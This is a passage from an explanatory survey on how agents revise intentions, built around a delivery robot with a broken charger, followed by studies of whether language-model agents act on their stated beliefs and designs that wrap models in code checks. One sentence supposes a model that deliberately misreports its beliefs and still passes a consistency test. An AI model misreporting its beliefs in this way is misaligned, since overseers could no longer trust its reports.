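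The courier is also weakly rational if it intends both deliveries without recharging, because it can perform each delivery separately and "A is delivered" does not contradict "B is delivered". Grant and colleagues deliberately leave out cases where one intended action affects whether the agent can perform another. The designer can work around this by specifying that delivering B gets the parcel there only if the courier has recharged or is not also delivering A. Intending both without recharging is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 7 for A alone.

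If several sets of intentions tie for the highest benefit, the agent picks the one that shares the most intentions with its old set. If there is still a tie, it picks the smallest of those still tied. For example, if the courier planned to take the river road to A and the canal path is just as good, it keeps to the river road. Grant and colleagues argue that smaller changes take less effort and make an agent more predictable to others.

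Because closeness only breaks ties, an agent may have to abandon a plan that still works. In their main example, a traveller in Paris wants to be in London, have a good meal and not be hungry. He intends to take a taxi to Orly airport, eat there and fly, with a value of 1,100 and a cost of 590, for a benefit of 510. Then his friend in London promises to take him to a fine restaurant. He no longer needs the airport meal, so he could take the bus and pick up takeaway food on the way, for a benefit of 560. His original plan is still possible, but the fifth axiom requires him to change it.

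Bratman wanted intentions to resist this kind of reconsideration. Grant and colleagues place their model somewhere between his approach and continual optimisation. The model seems closer to continual optimisation, since an agent has to change its intentions for any gain, however small.

### Orders from outside

An agent may also have to revise its attitudes because someone tells it to adopt an intention. Grant and colleagues describe four basic ways of doing this:

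- The agent adopts the intention only if it can do so without losing any benefit.
- It changes its beliefs so that the action seems possible and the result not yet achieved.
- It lowers the cost of the action to zero.
- It adds the result to its desires and gives it a high value.

The second kind of revision is risky for the courier. If an operator orders it to recharge, the courier comes to believe that it can recharge, so it has to give up its belief that the charger is broken or its belief that broken chargers don't work. This is sensible if the operator knows that someone has repaired the charger, but if the operator hasn't heard that the charger is broken, the courier has replaced a true belief with a false one. Grant and colleagues intend this kind of revision for cases where the agent assumes that the other party knows more.

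### The cost of finding the best set

The obvious way to revise intentions is to list every set of recipes, discard those that violate the first four axioms, and compare the rest, but 20 recipes already give over a million sets. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether an agent could do better than its present intentions is NP-complete, like the scheduling problem in the previous section. The problem is this hard even though they count revising beliefs as a single step, which in practice can also take a lot of computation.

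An agent can't easily narrow its search for the best set of intentions by looking only at sets similar to the old one. In one example, an agent has two possible actions and intends only the second, because it believes the result of the second brings about the result of the first. Depending on which belief it then adds or removes, the best set may contain both actions, either one, or neither.

### Beliefs that depend on intentions

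The model above also doesn't include times, so it can't represent that recharging at 9:00 lets the courier make a longer trip at 9:30. In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed treating an agent's beliefs and intentions as linked databases. The agent has to keep each database consistent, both internally and with the other.

In *GROVE*, a thesis on intention revision, Leask traces an important part of this approach to a 2007 paper by Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge. They distinguish strong beliefs, which don't depend on what the agent intends, from weak beliefs, which the agent holds only because it assumes it will carry out its intentions. The courier strongly believes that it has 10 units of charge and, until the bad news, that the charger works. Its weak beliefs are in the last column below.

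| Time | Intended action | Requirement | What the courier expects afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Recharge | A working charger | 15 units of charge |
| 9:30 | Deliver A | 6 units | A delivered, 9 units left |
| 10:30 | Deliver B | 5 units | B delivered, 4 units left |

When the courier learns that the charger is broken, it has to revise the table step by step:

1. It replaces the strong belief that the charger works.
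2. It drops the intention to recharge, which is now impossible.
3. It stops expecting to have 15 units at 9:30 and expects 10 instead.
4. It works out that delivering A would leave it with 4 units, one too few for B, so it has to drop one of the deliveries.
5. If it drops B, it stops expecting that B will arrive, and drops any intention that required this, such as photographing B on the customer's doorstep.

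Strong beliefs can force the courier to revise its intentions, and new intentions can change its weak beliefs. But changing its intentions never gives the courier a reason to change a strong belief, so it can't keep both deliveries in its plan by deciding that the charger works.

If the designer stored both kinds of belief together, the courier might keep a belief after losing its only basis for it. "I will have 15 units at 9:30" does not by itself contradict "the charger is broken", so a courier that changed as few beliefs as possible might keep both and run out of charge on the road. If it treated "B will be delivered" as an ordinary belief, it might also conclude that it no longer needed to deliver B, like the hero who stops rescuing Little Nell because he expects his rescue to succeed.

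### When beliefs and intentions fit together

Researchers who use the database approach disagree on what it means for beliefs and intentions to fit together. According to Leask, Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham call an agent's beliefs and intentions coherent if the requirements of all its intended actions are met together in at least one future it considers possible. This standard is lenient, because a courier that doesn't know whether the charger works could still intend both deliveries.

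In a later version by van Zee and co-authors (2020), an agent is committed to its intended actions as long as its database of beliefs and intentions is coherent. In this version, according to Leask, an action can provide what a later one requires. The courier doesn't need a strong belief that it will have 11 units when it leaves, because recharging would give it enough.

Van Zee and co-authors also give AGM-style postulates for revising such a database repeatedly, and prove a representation theorem. Such theorems usually show that a revision method satisfies the postulates exactly when it picks the best of the available results according to some suitable ranking. The courier's designer would still have to choose the ranking and build in any preference for A.

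### Intentions that have lost their purpose

An agent that checks only for coherence drops the intentions it can no longer carry out, but it may keep ones that no longer have a point. Suppose the courier also intends to text B's customer at 10:00 that the parcel is on its way. After dropping B, it can still send the text, so this intention remains coherent.

The Paris traveller has the same problem when bad weather makes his flight impossible. He wanted a taxi to the airport only to catch the flight, but he can still take one, so intending to is weakly rational. He gives up this intention because of the fifth axiom. The taxi and the airport meal would together cost 90 and be worth 70, while eating at home costs 20 and is worth 35.

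This solution works only if the pointless action has a cost. If the courier can send texts for free, its benefit is the same whether or not it texts B's customer. Since it breaks ties by keeping as many of its old intentions as possible, it sends the text, and the customer waits at home for a parcel that isn't coming. The designer could prevent this by giving the courier a desire not to mislead customers. A more general remedy is to record the purpose of each intention and drop the intention when that purpose is gone. CANPLAN2 records this kind of information when it links a subgoal to the goal it serves.

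### Choosing among possible futures

Leask argues that an agent should evaluate whole courses of action, because an intention that is possible on its own may not be possible alongside the others. An agent that uses GROVE, the model in the thesis, chooses what to do as follows:

1. For each goal, it lists every complete sequence of actions that would achieve it, by choosing a recipe for the goal and for each subgoal.
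2. It combines the sequences for different goals in every possible way, keeping the steps of each sequence in order. Some combinations leave out some of the goals.
3. It removes any combination in which one step would undo what a later step needs, or which it can't carry out given its beliefs. It also avoids steps towards goals that it believes it has already achieved.
4. It chooses one of the most preferred combinations that remain and takes the first step.

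The agent then observes the world, updates its goals and chooses again. The designer supplies the preferences, which can reflect costs, deadlines or the importance of each goal.

Before the charger breaks, the courier might most prefer a future in which it recharges, delivers A and then delivers B. Once the charger breaks, the courier removes every future that includes recharging. It also removes those with both deliveries, because either delivery would leave too little charge for the other. The remaining futures are delivering only A, delivering only B and doing nothing. If the courier ranks these by benefit, it delivers A. The designer doesn't need to specify separately what happens when the courier attempts both deliveries.

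A GROVE agent intends a goal if it would achieve that goal in *all* of its most preferred futures. If the courier ranked A and B equally, it would intend neither until its first step ruled one out. Bratman had argued that someone forms an intention just by choosing between equally attractive options. A GROVE agent instead forms the intention by starting to act on its choice.

### Keeping the progress already made

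The courier may get bad news after carrying out part of its plan. A GROVE agent keeps a record of its past actions and looks for futures that continue from them. Leask illustrates this with an agent that has to serve one customer coffee and another tea. If one customer cancels just after the agent has picked up a cup, the agent should use that cup for the other customer instead of starting again. The agent can also ignore recorded steps towards a plan that has failed.

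The agent compares only the remaining steps of each future, which gives it some reason to finish what it has started. Suppose the courier has already incurred half the cost of delivering A. Finishing the delivery now has a benefit of 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, up from 7 at the start, so the courier would ignore a new option with a benefit of 8. But it would switch to one with a benefit of 9, however disruptive the change, unless the designer included the disruption in its preferences. The courier also compares its futures again after every step, so it doesn't avoid the deliberation that Bratman wanted intentions to save.

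### What GROVE guarantees and what it takes to compute

Leask proves that a GROVE agent satisfies the first four axioms of Grant and colleagues, and the fifth if it ranks futures by benefit. The proof uses their assumption that actions don't affect one another. Without that assumption, the agent still satisfies the first four axioms in a world that doesn't change by itself. In a world that does change by itself, the agent always has a set of intentions that, as far as it knows, it could carry out, but it may have to abandon them later.

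Another result compares GROVE with a model by Harland and colleagues, in which goals move between states such as "pending", "active" and "suspended". If the world is static and actions never fail, an agent in their model could perform any sequence of actions that a GROVE agent with the same goals and plans performs. It could also perform some irrational sequences that GROVE excludes. Their model leaves the choice of which goals to activate to a separate, unspecified component, while GROVE uses preferences over futures to make that choice.

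The full version of GROVE can require an enormous amount of computation. Suppose each goal has just one recipe with four steps. There are 70 ways to interleave the steps for two goals, 34,650 for three and about 63 million for four. Alternative recipes add more, although the agent can discard combinations that don't work.

Leask therefore proposes a bounded version that samples possible futures instead of listing them all, and gives conditions under which the agent will still commit to a rational one. Sampling works well if good futures are fairly common. If one future in a hundred is good enough, 300 independent random samples will include at least one good future about 95% of the time. If only one in a million is good enough, the same number of samples will almost certainly include none. Good futures may be that rare when the courier has many parcels and tight deadlines, which is also when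 it most needs to plan well.

### What the courier should do

The approaches lead to different choices when the charger breaks:

| Approach | Remaining deliveries the courier may intend |
|---|---|
| Consistency alone | A, B or neither |
| Keeping as many intentions as possible | A or B |
| Databases of beliefs and intentions | A or B, if the designer's ranking favours keeping intentions |
| Weak rationality | A, B or neither; also both, because the axioms check each action separately |
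| All five axioms | A |
| GROVE | A if it ranks futures by benefit, but B if the designer gives priority to a promise to B's customer |

The courier may still be able to get B delivered if it treats the delivery as an end and not just as an action to keep or drop. Suppose another robot at the depot can take B for free. The courier can then deliver A itself and hand over B, for a benefit of 18 − 3 = 15. It would find this option in GROVE, or under the five axioms, if it has a recipe for handing over parcels. Just removing impossible actions from a database would not reveal it, because the courier also has to look for new means to the same end.

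The courier should also remember what it wanted. Suppose an engineer repairs the charger at 9:20, before the courier leaves. Under the five axioms, the courier still desires both deliveries, so it adopts its original plan again. A GROVE agent also keeps its list of goals when it can't pursue them all. But a database that contains only beliefs and intentions doesn't record that the courier still wants to deliver B, so the designer would have to store that desire elsewhere.

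In all these models, the courier either believes that the charger is broken or does not. If it were only fairly sure, it could lose expected value by recording the charger as broken, just as it could by treating a probably occupied charger as certainly occupied.

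## Testing whether language-model agents act on their beliefs

The courier's designer can look up what the courier believes about the charger, because she gave it a place to store that belief. Many newer agents run on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such an agent has no separate stores of beliefs, goals and intentions, so we have to infer its attitudes before we can test whether they are consistent.

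We could ask the model what it believes, decode its beliefs from its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), or infer them from what it does. Each method can mislead. The model's answer may have little to do with how it acts, and a decoder may find information that the model never uses. A choice is also usually compatible with several combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose the charger is equally likely to be free or occupied, and a courier leaves with parcel A at once instead of recharging first. It may wrongly believe that the charger is almost certainly occupied, or it may value A at more than 16, which would make leaving at once the better choice. It may also have the belief and values its designer intended but have failed to act on them.

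### Splitting the loss

To separate these explanations, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's expected loss into two parts. Let v(s, a) be the value to the agent of doing *a* in state *s*, and let E be the average over states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. The agent does *a*, and *a′* is any action it could have done.

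1. In a known state, the regret of *a* is the value of the best action there minus the value of *a*.
2. Averaged over the states, the expected regret is Δ = E[max v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)].
3. Now subtract and add back max E[v(s, a′)], the value of the best single action for an agent that doesn't know the state.
4. This gives Δ = R + I, where R = max E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)] and I = E[max v(s, a′)] − max E[v(s, a′)].

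R is the belief-action gap, the expected value the agent loses by not taking the action that is best by its own beliefs and values. I is the value of perfect information, the average gain the agent would get from learning the state before choosing.

For the courier that leaves with A at once, the sums are:

| | Charger free | Charger occupied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action for the actual state | 18 | 10 | 14 |
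| Recharge first | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| Leave with A at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The courier's expected regret is 14 − 10 = 4. The belief-action gap accounts for 13 − 10 = 3 of this, and the value of perfect information accounts for the other 14 − 13 = 1. If the courier had recharged first, its gap would have been 0 and its expected regret 1. We couldn't criticise it for that remaining regret, since it had no way to see the charger.

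### A language model in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues applied this split to gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model had to steer an agent through a 9 × 9 grid to a goal, collecting a key on the way to open a locked door. Before each move, the researchers gave it the whole grid as text and told it whether the agent was carrying the key. The model then wrote its reasoning and chose left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. For comparison, the researchers also made the model choose a move from the same grid before it had written any reasoning.

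The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a fact from the activations. One probe predicted the agent's position, another whether it had the key, and another whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states. The researchers trained them on 80% of the states and tested them on the rest.

The researchers estimated values by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values that would explain an agent's choices. They modeled the probability of a move as proportional to e^g, where g is the value of the state it leads to, and found the values that made the observed moves most probable. They did this separately for the moves before and after reasoning.

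| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | New states only, before | New states only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The last two columns cover the 762 decisions made in states absent from the probes' training data. The gap fell by 43% over all decisions and by 37% in those states. Expected regret fell much less, because the value of perfect information rose.

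So the moves after reasoning fit the decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. In new states, the most probable decoded position was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's moves did not become more consistent simply because its beliefs about its position were more precise.

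The model is unlikely to have really become less sure of its position, since it had access to the grid throughout. In 15 states, the researchers asked it directly whether each neighbouring cell was a wall. It answered correctly every time, while the probes made mistakes. The probes read only the last three tokens before the answer, which may contain more information about the chosen move than about the map. If so, part of the rise in the value of perfect information comes from map information that the probes could no longer read.

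### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model's reasoning at many points in 95 runs, which included 1,276 decisions, and made it choose a move at each point. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move no longer changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before committing, the model changed its preferred move six times on average.

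New beliefs explain few of the changes in the model's preferred move. At points along the way, the researchers asked the model six questions about its current surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked and still chose that direction. Three cases are too few to estimate how common this is, and the model gave its reports separately from its decisions, so it may not have used the same information in both.

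Changing the reasoning text had a large effect. The researchers added a sentence endorsing the move the model ranked second at that point, using only cases where the model eventually made a different move. If the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the endorsed one. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. But pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move just 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Researchers can therefore use a probe to find information in the activations that they can't easily use to change the action.

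"Commitment" has a weaker meaning here than it did for Bratman. The model's preferred move stops changing, but we can tell this only in retrospect, and nothing shows that the model was resisting reconsideration. The model also received no record of its earlier moves, so it had to decide afresh at every step and could have kept an intention to fetch the key only by forming it again each time.

### How much the gap tells us

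These results come from one small model on one fixed grid, where every move had a predictable result. A bigger worry is that the estimate of the model's values may be wrong. In new states, the estimated values predicted 45.2% of its moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the estimate is wrong, a move that seems to conflict with the model's values may be consistent with them.

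The test is also partly circular, because the researchers inferred the values from the same kind of choices that they then judged. If reasoning only made the moves more regular, the fitted values would predict them better, and the moves would tend to agree with those values. The gap could therefore shrink without the model getting any better at acting on what it believes.

The figures before and after reasoning also come from separately fitted values, which may not share a scale. Expressing the gap as a share of expected regret partly corrects for this, since multiplying all the values by the same number would leave the share unchanged. The share falls from 69% to 46% over all decisions and from 45% to 30% in the new states, so the fall in the gap is probably not just a change of scale, though this doesn't remove the circularity.

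As a control, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the moves on the shortest path to the goal instead of the model's own moves. The same activations predicted the shortest-path moves much better. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations contained enough information to pick out good moves that the model often failed to make. This is some of the best evidence for a gap between the information available to the model and its actions, because it doesn't depend on values inferred from the model's choices. But it doesn't show that the model wanted to take the shortest path.

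### One degree of belief and sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid activations and look only at answers. If a model has a degree of belief about some yes-or-no question, all the answers that depend on that question should vary together. They tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
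- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion;
- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment gives the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of the decisions were equivalent. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1). So the model should screen a patient under the rule "screen if the probability is at least 33.3%" exactly when it should accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. It should also make the same screening decision when a prompt says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

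Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1. For each decision *j*, they assumed that

log-odds of answering yes = α_j + β_j × (log-odds of z), with β_j above zero.

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which rises as p rises, so a model with a higher *z* is more likely to answer yes. Its threshold for a decision is the point where the log-odds of *z* equals −α_j/β_j and it is equally likely to answer yes or no. Stated probabilities scatter around *z* itself. After fitting α and β on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

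For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other answers combined. Adding a second number per case didn't improve the predictions.

More capable models also had thresholds closer to the ones in their instructions. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the action as a bet. This could be sensible risk aversion, but the difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

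A model's degree of belief may be specific to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This fits the grid-world result that adding one sentence could change the model's choice.

One study reports coherent models and the other a model that doesn't act on what it knows. Both findings can be true, because an agent can be predictable and still lose value. Suppose a courier recharges first only when it is more than 60% confident that the charger is free, although by its own values 20% is enough. The 60% threshold would predict its choices perfectly, but the courier would still lose 3 every time its confidence was 50%. The strongest models in the second study are also far more capable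 than gpt-oss-20b, and answering one question about a patient is a different task from finding a route.

We learn little about goals from either study. Smolin and Wilder either put the payoffs in the prompt or let the fitted thresholds account for the model's preferences. In the grid world, a high value for the cell next to the key may help predict a move towards it, but it doesn't show that the model has adopted the goal of getting the key or would keep that goal if the route changed.

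### Betting against one's own forecast

Earlier tests found larger mismatches. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' confidence with their actions in three experiments.

In the first, the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after their training data ended. The researchers obtained each model's probability for an event, then gave it the market's probability and $100 and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of its bets, and some, including the GPT models, chose the wrong side more than half the time. Six of the seven models could do the calculation, since they always chose the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin.

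However, the market's probability is also evidence. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance, and the market then gives it 80%. By its original belief, the model should bet against the event, because a ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen costs 20 cents and is worth 40. But a sensible forecaster might trust the market and move to 80%, and would then expect no profit from either bet. The models were told to bet on their own beliefs, which should prevent this, but we can't tell whether they kept the beliefs they had reported.

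The second experiment used trivia questions and a search tool that the models could call if they were unsure. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident. Most models did this to some extent, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the third experiment, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, giving up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones, while the two Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller models.

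A model is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Across the experiments, Pal and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between how well calibrated a model is and how consistently it acts on its confidence. A model can ignore good estimates or act consistently on poor ones.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, report a similar failure when models may decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. They found that models kept answering even when penalties were high, and scored far lower than they would have by following a simple rule based on their own stated confidence. The models often had useful estimates of their uncertainty but mostly failed to use them well when deciding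 whether to answer.

Stated confidence may also be a poor guide to what a model believes. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's chance of being right.

### Actions that reveal more than the report

Most of these tests need some assumption about what the model is trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed one that doesn't require the researcher to know the model's utilities. (Wilder is an author of this paper too.)

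Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probability left out. This can't happen with a near-rational agent that really believes 30%, whatever its utilities, because its belief should already include everything it knows about the disease. A second test is whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour matches that of some near-rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still pass.

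They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the patient that the stated probability lacked. Predicting the disease from both the decision and the probability, instead of the probability alone, reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. On the second test, the choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly did not in one.

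So the stated probabilities were incomplete, but only slightly for the stronger models. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the first test with their inferred *z* in place of a stated probability, the average shortfall for highly capable models was below 5%. We can probably use a strong model's stated probability as a rough measure of the belief it acts on, if we first check it on the task we care about.

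### Knowing the rule and not following it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model acts on a calculation it has just written down. Google's Gemma 2 27B played 64 versions of a game, each lasting 50 steps, in which it repeatedly chose among buttons with different average rewards. A good player must sometimes try the less familiar buttons, because one of them may be the best.

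A standard rule for this, called UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each button's average reward. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less often, and the player presses the button with the highest total. The researchers asked the model to write out the rule, calculate the totals and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

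The model works out which button the rule favours and then presses another. This looks like akrasia, but it may not be a clear case, because the model need not rely on its written calculation when choosing, and the researchers had told it to follow the rule.

The researchers also trained smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding good results. Both played better, and the 2B model tried more buttons, though still too few. Making the model try every button before choosing for itself was simpler and helped more. With that rule, the 27B model almost matched the UCB player. It could apparently choose well among buttons it had tried, and its main weakness was exploring new ones.

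### Goals over a long task

All these experiments test single decisions or a series of decisions with a fixed aim. To test whether an agent keeps its goals consistent over a long task, we would have to change something halfway. Suppose a language model is running the courier and has planned to recharge and make both deliveries. We tell it that the charger has broken, then send it unrelated messages for an hour. If it later leaves with both parcels, its intentions can't all succeed given what we told it.

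We would still have to find out why. The agent may have lost track of the message about the charger, in which case the failure is in its beliefs. If it tells us the charger is broken when we ask, it may have failed to revise its intentions. But asking could remind it, so we should ask in a separate copy of the conversation and let the original continue.

We also need to distinguish dropping a goal for a reason from losing it. The courier should give up delivery B if the customer cancels it, but if B disappears from its plans without a cancellation, the change is unjustified. The test by Ward and colleagues could help, because it checks whether an agent changes its behaviour when someone guarantees an outcome. If another robot is certain to deliver B and the courier still heads for B's address, delivering B was probably not its reason for going there.

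### Putting checks around a language model

Instead of hoping that a language model will keep its attitudes consistent, a designer can store its goals and intentions outside it and let ordinary code check them. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes a design of this kind. The language model suggests beliefs and drafts plans, but it can't act on them directly. Three sets of rules, all familiar from BDI agents, control what happens to its suggestions:

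- Adoption filters decide when a possible goal becomes an intention, for example after a check that it is feasible or after a human approves it.
- Execution monitors watch whether the conditions for an intention still hold.
- Reconsideration policies specify how often the agent replans and which signals make it do so.

Suppose the language model proposes delivering both parcels without recharging. The adoption filter adds up the charge required and rejects the plan because the total, 11, exceeds 10. If the model proposes recharging first, the filter accepts that plan and stores it. When the charger breaks, the monitor detects that a condition has failed, and the reconsideration policy prompts the model for a new plan. This process doesn't rely on the model's memory of the conflict, because the code checks for it every time.

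Nowaczyk's example is an imaginary agent that looks after electric service vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the language model suggests a cause and a response, such as running a simulation and then limiting the vehicle's power. Other components check the commands against fixed rules and run the simulation before anything happens to the vehicle. If a check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a human.

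This design prevents one kind of mismatch between belief and action, because the agent can't carry out a plan that conflicts with its stored beliefs, provided the rules cover that kind of conflict. But the stored beliefs may be wrong. If the language model reads "the charger's light is flashing" and records that the charger is free, the filter will approve a plan based on that mistake. A strict filter may also reject good plans, as can happen in Bratman's design. Nor can the filter add good plans that the language model missed.

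Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, report that every year researchers propose dozens of frameworks combining BDI agents with machine learning. They also worry about a trend of designers relying on the learned model and dropping explicit beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary, which they think makes reliable systems harder to engineer.

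Evidence for the separate parts of a hybrid is uneven:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Making a language model try every option first | Measured by Schmied and colleagues, in simple button games |
| Training a language model on the results of its choices | Measured by Schmied and colleagues, in button games and noughts and crosses |
| Filtering options against existing plans | Measured by Pollack in Tileworld, without a language model |
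| Checking goals for conflicts over resources | Measured by Shaw and colleagues in simulations, without a language model |
| Adoption filters, monitors and reconsideration policies around a language model | Proposed by Nowaczyk, with an imaginary example |

Good results in Tileworld may not carry over to a hybrid, because the agents there had goals in a form that a program could check. A hybrid first has to translate a language model's text into that form and can make mistakes. To find out whether the checks are worth having, a designer could run the same language model on the same deliveries with and without them, and count both the good and the bad plans they block.
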